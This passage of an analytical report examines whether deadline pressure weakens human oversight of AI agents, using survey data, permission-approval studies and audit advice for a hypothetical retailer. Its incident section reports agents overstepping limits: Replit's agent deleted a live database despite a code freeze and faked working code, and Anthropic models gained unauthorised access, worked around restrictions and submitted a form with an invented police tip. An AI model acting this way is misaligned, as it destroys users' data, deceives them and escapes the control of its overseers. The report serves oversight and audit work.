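HealthCare.gov is good evidence that a deadline can override a security check, but weaker evidence that this leads to harm. The website failed on its first day because of too little capacity and faulty software, not a break-in. CMS also let four states connect to its data system with unresolved security problems, and said no data had been compromised as a result. In 2014 GAO still found weak password controls and missing software updates, so meeting the conditions had not made the system fully secure.

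### What people who use agents say about time pressure

There is little direct evidence that deadlines loosen control over agents. The best so far is in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115 others. The table shows answers from the 107 survey respondents who reached the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer.

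| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving them by default | 20.6% |
| Becoming less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Letting the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Sometimes cutting or skipping review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload | 42.1% |

The last answer combines three causes, so it's impossible to tell from the 42.1% how many people were short of time. Deadlines appear separately only in the interviews. One developer described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

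The respondents described their own habits, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts and social media. The researchers did not ask whether anyone's project was late or failing. A programmer ignoring a prompt is also different from a project director widening the access of an agent that thousands of customers will use. The study makes the prediction's fourth link, that teams cut checks to fit, more plausible for agents, but doesn't test it.

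Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This makes sense if the main fear is that an agent will delete something, but reading can also do permanent harm, because a leak can't be undone. Secret leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. The retailer's decision to let its agent read every order would probably have seemed the safest of its four changes.

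### Human approval is weaker evidence than it looks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another decided only on actions that an AI reviewer passed to them, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

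The people who approved every action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones, and those with the AI reviewer allowed 46%. Those who wrote rules allowed 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules sent back to them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

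It is not clear why writing rules made people more permissive, but they may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added participants directly to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 people in the group who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and many may have welcomed the offer.

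The experiment had no deadline, so it didn't test the effect of rescue pressure, but it shows why an approval log is weak evidence of control. A log from the rule-writing group would contain a human decision behind 90% of the overreaching actions that went ahead. An auditor at the retailer should sample approved refunds and check whether each followed the refund policy.

### Separating fatigue from deadline pressure

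A tired clerk and a rushed clerk may both approve a wrong refund, but the remedies differ. A clerk who handles 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks, and moving the launch to November would not change that. The retailer would have to send each clerk fewer requests or make bad ones easier to spot. If the clerk is hurrying because the director wants the backlog gone by Friday, a later launch might help a lot.

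In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic mentions no deadline, so something like fatigue from repeated prompts is a more likely reason for the decline than time pressure.

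However, fatigue can't explain most of these failures, because even the testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, so more rest or time wouldn't have helped. For example, a routine-looking command ran a script with harmful code inside.

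The retailer could separate the causes by looking at how long clerks spend on each approval. These figures are invented.

| | First hour of shift | Last hour of shift |
|---|---|---|
| July | 60 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Late September | 20 seconds | 15 seconds |

The fall within July's shifts looks like fatigue, since the launch was still far away. The fall in the first hour, from 60 seconds to 20, happened while clerks were fresh, so it needs another explanation, which could be the deadline or practice. Practice usually speeds people up gradually, so if the times dropped suddenly in the week when the chief executive announced the launch date, the deadline is the more likely cause.

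The auditor should compare hours with similar numbers of requests. A rushed rollout can also cause fatigue, for example if the team has not finished the refund rules and the agent passes every unclear case to a clerk.

### When automatic approval is safer

Because people approve so many commands, replacing them with an automatic reviewer may be an improvement. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers, and did equally well in long and short sessions. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more.

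Anthropic ran this study on its own product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were also not protecting their own work. Automatic mode also did better in the company's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. These figures are harder to interpret because people choose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

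Wang and colleagues took the industry's reliance on human reviewers as evidence that companies could not yet trust automatic ones. Their review ended in April 2026, and Anthropic began making its automatic mode the default that August, which weakens their argument.

An automatic reviewer that catches destructive computer commands may be much worse at noticing that a customer has claimed twice for the same broken chair. The retailer would have to test this, for example by mixing 50 bad refund requests into the ordinary ones and comparing how many the clerks and the automatic reviewer catch. If the automatic reviewer catches more, replacing the clerks is not a safety shortcut, even in the last week before launch. It probably is a shortcut if the team switches because the queue is too long and never runs the comparison.

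The retailer should also check which bad requests the reviewer misses. Different clerks make different mistakes, but an automatic reviewer may approve the same kind of false claim every time, and a fraudster who discovers this can keep making that kind of claim.

Switching off approval without replacing it is harder to defend, though evidence of how much harm it causes is limited. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of coding agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, along with some weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. Of these, 80 (28%) involved actions that ran under automatic approval. Like the inquiries into Phoenix and TSB, the reports leave out the times when nothing went wrong, so the 28% needs to be compared with how often people use automatic approval in general. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, which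 is a similar share. The comparison is rough, because the study covered 13 products and an earlier period, and people may skip the checks mainly when little is at stake. But the 80 reports alone don't show that automatic approval is especially dangerous.

### How many organisations review access first

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 people who manage Microsoft 365 at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees. Only 43% said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools on their data. 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it.

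Syskit, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing permissions in Microsoft 365, so it benefits if readers find these figures alarming. The article's headline overstates the result, because the other 57% includes organisations that did a partial review. But respondents were describing their own area of responsibility, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their care. The true share with a thorough review could be higher or lower than 43%. The survey also did not cover whether rollouts were late, so it shows that weak permissions discipline is common but not that rescue pressure causes it.

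It is more useful for an auditor to compare what organisations are confident about with what they can prove. In the same survey, 91% of respondents were confident that they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach. When asked about access to the organisation's data in general, only 4% said they could give an outside auditor a complete report within an hour, and 55% would need at least a day. An hour is a demanding limit, but Zorz describes a similar gap in a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% claimed they could see what AI systems access, while 49% could audit every action an agent takes.

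Zorz also reports that 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. That isn't necessarily slippage, because the models have improved and some of those approvals may have been pointless. A more worrying finding is that 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

### A short permissions audit

An auditor should ask for records and demonstrations instead of assurances, because nearly everyone is confident about their agents' access. The retailer could produce most of the following within a day or two.

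| What to ask for | Answer that suggests slippage |
|---|---|
| A list of the agent's current access, exported from the order and payment systems | The team sends the January design document instead |
| The name and owner of every account the agent uses | One of them belongs to a member of staff |
| Every permission change since the project fell behind, with the reason and approver | Access only grew, mostly in the last few weeks |
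| All standing approvals and automatic modes | Nobody can list them, or say what reviews the actions |
| Temporary exceptions, with signatures, conditions and end dates | An end date has passed, or there never was one |
| Approval times and refusal rates for each week | Clerks take a few seconds and almost never refuse |
| A live attempt to refund £150 without approval and to open another customer's order | Either one works |

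The live attempt is probably the most informative item, because it doesn't depend on records being correct. The auditor should run it on the exact account and settings planned for launch, using a test order and a test customer.

Some of these answers can have good explanations. Access often grows in the weeks before a launch because the team is connecting the last systems. A low refusal rate is normal if nearly all the requests are valid, so the auditor needs to include some bad requests before blaming the clerks. A staff login is harder to excuse, because even if the agent needs everything the senior clerk can do, the retailer could give the same permissions to a separate account and keep the agent's records separate from the clerk's.

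When the team no longer knows which permissions the agent needs, it can put the agent back on the original restricted account for a day of the pilot, look at each task that fails, and grant only the access that task requires. Some tasks, such as a refund to an expired card, may come up only once a month, so the team should expect a few more failures after launch and have a clerk ready to handle them while it decides whether to grant the missing permission.

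## Judging whether bad news reaches the people who decide

The retailer's head of risk may discover that the agent is using a senior clerk's login, but the board can't act on this until somebody tells it. Suppose a tester finds that the agent refunded the wrong customer in 9 of 200 test runs, which is just as serious. The test lead tells the project director about "some matching errors, with a fix under way". The director tells the chief executive that refund accuracy is above 95%, which is true. The chief executive tells the board that refunds are on track for 1 October.

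In this example of the mum effect, nobody lied, but staff softened the bad news until the board learned nothing from it. It would have been the deaf effect if the directors had received the tester's figure and moved on to the next item without discussing it.

Bad news can fail to affect a decision because staff soften it before it reaches the board or because the board ignores it. Protecting testers who speak up won't solve the second problem. To tell which happened, an auditor can trace one known fault through the company's records. If the fault is in the test log but not in the board's papers, staff probably softened it. If it is in the papers but the minutes record no response, the board probably ignored it.

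### Why staff keep quiet

Keil (1998), in *Blowing the Whistle*, interviewed 42 information systems auditors about troubled software projects, and about 30 of the interviews covered reporting bad news. In an earlier survey, auditors had mostly agreed that detecting and reporting escalation was part of their job, but many of the interviewees were unwilling to do it. One said that telling an executive vice-president to stop a favourite project would be "career suicide". Another had lost a job after raising the alarm and, with a house and family to support, would not do it again. The study is better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how often they do, because the interviewees were volunteers and Keil doesn't count how many stayed silent.

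Experiments have tested some of the reasons people withhold bad news. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied how much damage silence would cause and how much wrongdoing the project involved, and these factors helped to explain people's reluctance to report. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) varied who was to blame and how urgent the problem was. People could be more willing to report a fault when an outside supplier had caused it, provided the supplier couldn't hide it completely. The retailer's staff may therefore be more willing to report a weakness in the rented model than a mistake in the instructions they wrote themselves.

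Park and colleagues also suggest that managers can encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to fix defects before delivery. This is slight evidence against the idea that deadlines discourage people from reporting problems. But urgency had only an indirect effect, and laboratory participants don't risk their jobs by speaking up.

The best-known estimate of how often status reports are slanted comes from Snow, Keil and Wallace. According to Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, it was based on a simulation model, the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. It suggests that 60% of status reports on high-risk IT projects are biased and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so about 40% of all reports are too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. The 60% is a rough guess because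 the sample was so small, but the estimate is a useful reminder that some managers exaggerate their problems, perhaps to get more time or money.

A report can also be wrong because its writer is mistaken. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) separates error in judging a project's state from bias in reporting it, and finds that together they can make the reported status very inaccurate. Suppose the manager of a project in serious trouble has an 80% chance of realising it and, having realised it, a 60% chance of saying so. The chance of an honest warning is then $0.8 \times 0.6$, or 48%. Better tests would raise the first probability, and making it safer to report bad news would raise the second.

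### How audited projects hid their problems

Auditing can make reporting worse. Keil, Smith and their colleagues studied nine IT projects in one US state, where an oversight body could cut off a project's funding. They held 118 interviews with 95 people. When they chose the projects, the oversight body rated eight of the nine "green", meaning routine. The researchers found misreporting in all but one.

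Most of the tactics involved true statements, so they would be easy to copy in an agent rollout. The right-hand column is invented.

| What a state project did | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|
| Reported the project as complete and moved 31 days of unfinished work into later phases too small for oversight | Report refund testing as complete and move two-card refunds to "phase 2" |
| Kept its release dates by putting fewer functions in each release, without explaining this | Launch on 1 October without several promised features and report only the date |
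| Included the details of an impossible training schedule but did not list it as a risk | Put "nine weeks of checks" in an annex and "launch in four weeks" on the first page |
| Reported the budgeted hourly rate for contractors instead of the actual rate | Report the number of test runs planned instead of the number completed |

Keil and colleagues describe a cycle of distrust. Project teams thought the oversight body's questions were unfair and useless, so they told it as little as they could. The auditors took this as incompetence or deceit and asked more questions, which made the teams even more evasive. One manager said that public criticism made staff "start hiding things".

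In the one project without misreporting, the team had met the auditors and agreed with them on what its reports should contain. This is only one case, and nobody tested whether such a meeting would have helped the other projects. The projects were public and their managers had to answer questions in open hearings, so a private company might see less misreporting.

The researchers advise managers to make audits fair, transparent and useful to the people being audited, and to have both sides reveal their methods. The auditors had kept a list of over 100 checks secret because they feared teams would write reports to fit it. The retailer's head of risk could meet both concerns by telling the team what makes a conversation count as an error, but not which conversations they will read.

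### What a second route to the board adds

The tester's warning has to pass through four people: the tester, the test lead, the project director and the chief executive. If each has an 80% chance of passing it on intact, the chance that it reaches the board is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

So the board would miss most serious warnings, even though everyone in the chain is usually honest.

Now suppose the head of risk sees the test results directly and also has an 80% chance of reporting the problem to the board. The board misses the warning only if both routes fail, so the chance that it hears is

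$$1 - (1 - 0.41)(1 - 0.8) \approx 0.88$$

To do as well without the head of risk, each of the four people would have to pass on about 97% of warnings. Adding one route is probably easier than making four people that candid.

The benefit depends on the second route being independent of the first. If the head of risk learns about problems only from the test lead's weekly report, both routes fail whenever the tester or the test lead keeps quiet, and the chance that the board hears about a problem is about 59%. An organisation chart would show the head of risk reporting straight to the board whether or not the routes are independent, so an auditor should ask where the head of risk gets information.

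These probabilities are invented, and people in one company are unlikely to behave independently, so a warning might almost never get through where everyone is afraid but nearly always get through in an open company. Managers also have to filter, because a board that heard about every defect would struggle to find the important ones. The retailer could list a few events that always go directly to the audit committee, such as a refund to the wrong customer or a missed pass mark.

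Canada's Phoenix pay system had no such route. The Auditor General of Canada found that no oversight body independent of the project's management advised the deputy minister on the project's status. An earlier government-commissioned review by the consultancy Goss Gilroy helps explain why this mattered. According to the Ottawa Business Journal, the consultants found that briefings on the rollout covered only positive news and that the department had a strong culture against "speaking truth to power".

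The consultants also found that officials ignored most of the concerns people did raise, including warnings from Health Canada and the Canadian Coast Guard that Phoenix couldn't handle their payrolls. An independent adviser might have told the deputy minister about problems the cheerful briefings left out, but that would have helped only if the deputy minister listened.

### When a warning arrives and nothing happens

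Several of the auditors in Keil's interviews had reported problems clearly, but to no effect. One thought executives doubted the warning because the head of information systems, the operations manager and the project manager were all telling them something different. Another wrote many reports and was eventually taken to lunch, thanked and told that the company "won't be needing you anymore". But some warnings worked. An audit manager's warning that a new system could crash the core business led one company to cancel the project.

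*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) reports a role-playing experiment on how people respond to warnings about a project. Participants were more likely to see a warning as relevant when it came from a credible auditor, and those who saw it as relevant were more willing to stop or redirect the project. The reporter's gender also affected how relevant the warning seemed.

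The experiment in Cuellar's *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (2007) is closer to the retailer's go-live decision. Each of 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to choose between putting the system into use and holding it for more testing. The warning seemed more relevant to the students when the reporter was credible and when reporting problems was part of that person's job. Students with no project of their own may listen more readily than a director who has promised investors a date, so the experiment is better evidence about what affects whether people listen than about how often executives ignore warnings.

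Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, lists an exaggerated sense of control and a highly political workplace as conditions that make decision makers more likely to ignore bad news. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, found that men perceived less risk than women did and were more likely to ignore the warning. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, propose that decision makers are more likely to heed a messenger they see as a partner than an opponent. That would fit the cycle of distrust in the US state, although an auditor who becomes too friendly with a project may stop challenging it.

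The retailer can make a warning harder for its directors to ignore, even if it can't make them good listeners. The head of risk could send the tester's finding to the board in their own name, with the nine conversations attached and an estimate of what the same error rate would cost after launch. The retailer could also require the board to reply in writing within a week, saying what it will do or why it won't act, because directors can forget an awkward remark in a meeting much more easily than a document they signed.

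### Why an agent's failures are easy to miss

The mum and deaf effects both require somebody to know about the problem, and with agents it is quite possible that nobody does. If the retailer's old order system failed, it would usually show an error message or stop working. But when the agent misreads the refund policy, it writes a polite, confident reply saying the return period has ended. If the customer believes it and goes away, the system records the conversation as resolved without human help.

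The pilot's main measure therefore counts some failures as successes. Suppose the agent settled 450 of 1,000 conversations but gave a wrong answer in 40 of those 450. The dashboard shows 45%, although the agent settled only 41% correctly. Usage measures are even less informative, because a customer who has to ask the same question three times adds three conversations to the total.

Incomplete logs make such errors hard to find later. If a log records that the agent paid a £60 refund but not which order it looked at or which version of the policy it had, a reviewer can't tell a mistake from a permitted exception.

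It is also often unclear who should monitor AI. Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who was responsible for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty in monitoring it was that a different team was responsible.

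The person responsible for the numbers may also need them to look good. At the retailer, the project director's team calculates the settlement rate, and the team now wants the supplier's dashboard to replace the weekly reading of conversations. If the supplier charges for each settled conversation, it earns more when "settled" is defined loosely. The weekly reading was also meant to give the audit committee its own source of information, so dropping it would remove the second route for bad news to reach the board.

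### Confidence compared with practice

Surveys suggest that many organisations are more confident in their control of agents than their practices justify. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells security software for agents. Cequence says they worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 48.5% were "very confident" and 45.5% "somewhat confident" that their agents had no more access than they needed. That makes 94%, but only 32.7% said they gave each agent just the access its task required.

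Even if everyone who limited agents' access to the task was also confident, at least 61% of all respondents were confident without having done so. Some may have had a reason, since 38.1% gave agents broad access but reviewed it periodically, and "somewhat confident" is a modest claim. But at least 15.8% of respondents were very confident without limiting access, which is harder to excuse.

The 32.7% figure also comes from survey answers. Nobody inspected the agents' accounts, so the share that would pass an audit could be even lower.

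Economist Enterprise, the business-services arm of The Economist Group, surveyed 804 senior decision makers at large companies that already used agents. Rubrik, which sells software for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes, sponsored the survey. The table compares some of the survey's results, and one of Splunk's, with what respondents said about their practice. The Economist Enterprise figures come from the survey's announcement, *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026).

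| Survey | What respondents believed or wanted | What they said they had |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | 92% were confident that their governance could keep pace with agents | 46% could not easily produce a full record of an agent's last 30 days |
| Economist Enterprise | 95% had targets for how quickly to recover from an incident | 30% had robust, fully tested ways to undo an agent's actions |
| Splunk | 85% thought it important to see when AI makes things up | 58% could monitor for this effectively |

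The sponsors all sell remedies for the problems their surveys found, and some of their claims go beyond the survey answers. Two thirds of the organisations in the Economist Enterprise survey lacked *full* visibility into their agents. A Rubrik executive turned this into a claim that two thirds "cannot tell you what their agents did five minutes ago", but an organisation that can follow nine of its ten agents would also lack full visibility.

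Incident figures also depend heavily on definitions. In the EMA survey, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, including 36% that caught the problem before it did harm. Economist Enterprise reports that 98% had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident", but its announcement does not define the term. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a more telling result from the EMA survey, in which seven organisations said they usually learned of out-of-scope behaviour first from a customer or partner.

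In EMA's survey, 67.8% of respondents said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped an agent deployment. According to SecureWorld, the report treats this as a sign that governance arrives late. It may also be a sign that oversight is working, since somebody at those organisations had the power to delay or stop a deployment and used it.

The survey firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and 45% believed their staff used AI output without checking it, while 37% said AI had caused confusion about who owned a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The questions covered AI in general, including chatbots and writing tools. Pogorelec quotes the chief executive of the consultancy Avanade about the results but does not name a sponsor.

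Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. Pogorelec gives no figure for slower companies, so this can't show that speed was the cause. None of these surveys compares late rollouts with on-time ones.

### Whether better records make oversight easier

Agents could be easier to oversee than people. A clerk who wrongly refuses a refund by telephone may leave only a note saying "customer advised". An agent's software can log every message, every record the agent opened and every payment it requested. Nobody has to risk their career to create those entries, so this part of the reporting chain could be free of the mum effect. An auditor could also search a year of conversations for a particular error in an afternoon.

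This advantage depends on what the retailer records. For each conversation, a useful log would contain:

- the customer's request and everything the agent told them
- the orders and policy documents the agent read
- the versions of the model, instructions and refund policy
- every action it attempted, with the amount, the account it used and whether the action succeeded
- any human approval, with the clerk's name and the time taken
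- what happened afterwards, such as a complaint, a repeat contact or a reversed payment

The payment system should keep its own record of refunds, because the agent's summary of what it did could be wrong. The project team shouldn't be able to edit or delete that record.

Someone then has to read the conversations. At 10,000 a day and three minutes each, reading a week's worth would take 3,500 hours, or about 93 full-time employees. The retailer planned to have two people read 100 randomly chosen conversations a week, which would take five hours. If 1% of conversations contain an error, about 700 customers are affected each week, but the sample has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Over four weeks, that chance falls to about 2%. Reading a random sample is therefore a good way to estimate how well the agent works over a month but a poor way to catch a sudden fault.

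Automatic checks can cover every conversation, but only for faults that somebody has thought of beforehand. Dasher (2026), in *Agents Without Guardrails*, gives the example of a customer-support agent with permission to issue refunds. Each of several hundred refunds could be within the agent's permissions even though the total shows that something has gone badly wrong. Dasher works for Cequence, but the retailer needn't buy anything elaborate to count refunds by the hour and look for two refunds on the same item.

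The people who read the sample and receive the alerts should work outside the project and report to the audit committee. Otherwise the retailer will have a perfect record in place of a tester who might soften bad news, but only the project director will see that record. Better logs make problems easier to discover, but executives can ignore logs at least as easily as they can ignore an auditor.

### Questions for the board

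A board can ask for things that a softened report leaves out, such as names, dates and original records. The retailer's directors could ask for these in September.

| Question | What a full answer contains |
|---|---|
| What was the last serious problem, and when did we hear about it? | The date someone first recorded it, the date it reached the board, and who held it in between |
| How many "settled" conversations did someone outside the project check? | The number checked, the number wrong and how that person chose them |
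| What did last month's report promise for this month? | The fate of every item, including those missing from the new report |
| What work has moved to a later phase since June? | A list of tasks, with the reason for each move and the risk that remains |
| Which warnings has the project decided not to act on? | The original wording, the person who decided and their reason |
| What did the agent do in this conversation, which we picked this morning? | A full reconstruction from the logs, produced the same day |
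| Would the head of risk launch on 1 October? | A yes or no with reasons, given without the project director in the room |

A director who can't answer immediately may just not have the figures available, so the board should send most of the questions a week ahead and hold back only the choice of conversation. One chief information officer in the US state study phoned the toughest questioner before each hearing to find out what they would ask, and found the hearings far easier than colleagues did. If the board uses the answers to embarrass the project director, next month's answers will probably be vaguer.

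If the director says that no warnings were rejected, the board has some reason to doubt it. In a project this far behind its plan, somebody has almost certainly raised a concern that the director decided not to act on. The board could ask the testers and the refund clerks the same question separately and compare their answers with the director's.

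## Asking whether rescue pressure is really the cause

Suppose the board questions the retailer's team and learns that it has dropped or weakened 14 planned checks. The 1 October launch date may not be the cause, since a team on a comfortable schedule might have skimped on the same 14 checks. The cause matters because moving the launch to November would restore only the checks that the team skimped on because of the deadline.

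There are at least four other possible explanations for safety shortcuts. The company may be in a general hurry to adopt agents, or it may be afraid of a competitor. Its staff may be tired of approval requests, or nobody may have realised that a check was necessary. Each explanation implies a different timing for the shortcuts.

| Explanation | When checks weaken | Likely effect of moving the launch to November |
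|---|---|---|
| Rescue pressure | After bad news, and more so as the launch date approaches | The team resumes many of the dropped checks |
| General haste to adopt | From the first day, even in projects that are going well | Little change |
| Competition | When a rival launches something similar, and at several companies at once | Little change while the rival is ahead |
| Approval fatigue | As people handle more requests, whatever the schedule | Little change unless there are fewer requests |
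| Ignorance | From the start, because nobody planned the check | No change until somebody explains the risk |

If haste is the cause, the retailer's team was probably already dropping checks in February, before anyone knew the pilot would disappoint. To find out, an auditor has to date the dropped checks and compare the share of due checks that the team dropped before and after the bad pilot result. Suppose the team dropped 4 of the 20 checks due before the result and 10 of the 40 due afterwards. The number of dropped checks more than doubled, but the share rose only from 20% to 25%. Most projects schedule many of their checks just before launch, so a simple count will tend to make the deadline look like the cause.

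Ignorance leads to missing checks, not safety shortcuts. It may explain much of what Syskit found about permissions reviews, and so may haste.

These causes can work together. Fear of a competitor might have led the retailer's board to approve an unrealistic June date, and missing that date then created the rescue pressure. An auditor therefore has to estimate, for each dropped check, whether the team would have kept it if the project had been on time.

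### Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr says the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had spent over 100 hours in nine days building the app by giving the agent instructions in ordinary language.

The project was already in some trouble. According to Gizmodo, the agent had created a fake algorithm that made the app appear to work, and by the seventh day it had done things Lemkin had explicitly told it not to do. But the most important missing check had never existed, so pressure did not remove it. Replit apps used a single database for both development and live customer data, so the agent could reach the live records from the beginning. Wang and colleagues mention the deletion in a passage about access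 that widens over time, but in SaaStr's account nobody had widened the agent's access.

Lemkin had also tried to add a control by declaring a code freeze and repeating it in 11 all-caps warnings. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could ignore it. Ignorance explains this case better than rescue pressure does, since SaaStr's team had never imagined that the two databases were the same one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", as Fortune (2025) reports, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

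The Amazon case is harder to judge because the accounts conflict. In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Its unnamed sources, quoted by PC Gamer, said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. One said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

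Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it. It also denied that a second event the newspaper reported had affected AWS. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

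Whether the agent or the engineer was to blame matters little here. Amazon accepts that the access controls were wrong, and it has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that the engineer hadn't needed a colleague's approval. None of these accounts describes a late or failing project. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had encouraged employees to use Kiro instead of competitors' tools, which fits haste or competition better than rescue pressure. Knowing when and why the engineer got those permissions could change this conclusion. Amazon reviews its incidents internally and probably knows both, but it left them out of its public reply.

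Two other cases come from Anthropic's testing of its own models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes models gaining unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The cause looks like ignorance, since at least one of the two companies was wrong about how the test worked.

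In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the form contained an invented tip to the police. Better barriers between the agents and real websites might have prevented much of this, but there is no sign that Anthropic had removed such barriers to rescue a failing project. It responded by cutting off web access in all its internal tests.

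None of these four incidents is a clear example of a team removing a planned check because its project was late. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because companies seldom publish their schedules with incident reports. Canada's auditors relied partly on executives' emails to learn why those executives cancelled the Phoenix pilot, and nobody has published equivalent emails from Replit or Amazon.

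Replit, Amazon and Anthropic all tightened their controls after bad news, but the news was of unauthorised or harmful actions rather than a missed milestone, so these cases contradict the prediction less directly than they may seem to. A deleted database suggests that the checks were too weak, so the obvious response is to add more, whereas a missed milestone suggests that the project is too slow, and the checks are one of the things slowing it down. The same company could plausibly tighten its controls after an outage and loosen them after a delay.

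### Signs that organisations are becoming more careful

Two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that organisations tightened their controls in mid-2026. The surveys asked whether organisations would let agents change live systems on the basis of automated test results, without human review. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that this share fell to 56% in August, while the share who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

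The two surveys sampled separate groups of self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, so they can't show that any particular organisation changed its mind. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 16% of whom worked at organisations without autonomous agents. The 56% figure is therefore based on roughly 118 people and has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the July group was about as large, the 19-point fall has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

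The mix of respondents also changed. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one. In July 88% of this group accepted automated approval or were building towards it, which implies about 65% among everyone else. If nobody's views had changed, the August mix should have produced

$$0.53 \times 88\% + 0.47 \times 65\% \approx 77\%$$

The change in seniority should therefore have raised the figure slightly. A better reason for doubt is that use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. Adoption is unlikely to have grown that much in a month, so the August respondents probably differed from the July ones in some other way.

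Even a real fall wouldn't refute the prediction, because VentureBeat's published results don't separate late projects from those on schedule. Struggling companies could have become less careful even as companies in general became more careful. The fall counts against the idea that general haste is steadily reducing the use of human approval. It may also be another reaction to visible failures. Of the August respondents whose organisations tested agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or other AI feature pass those tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

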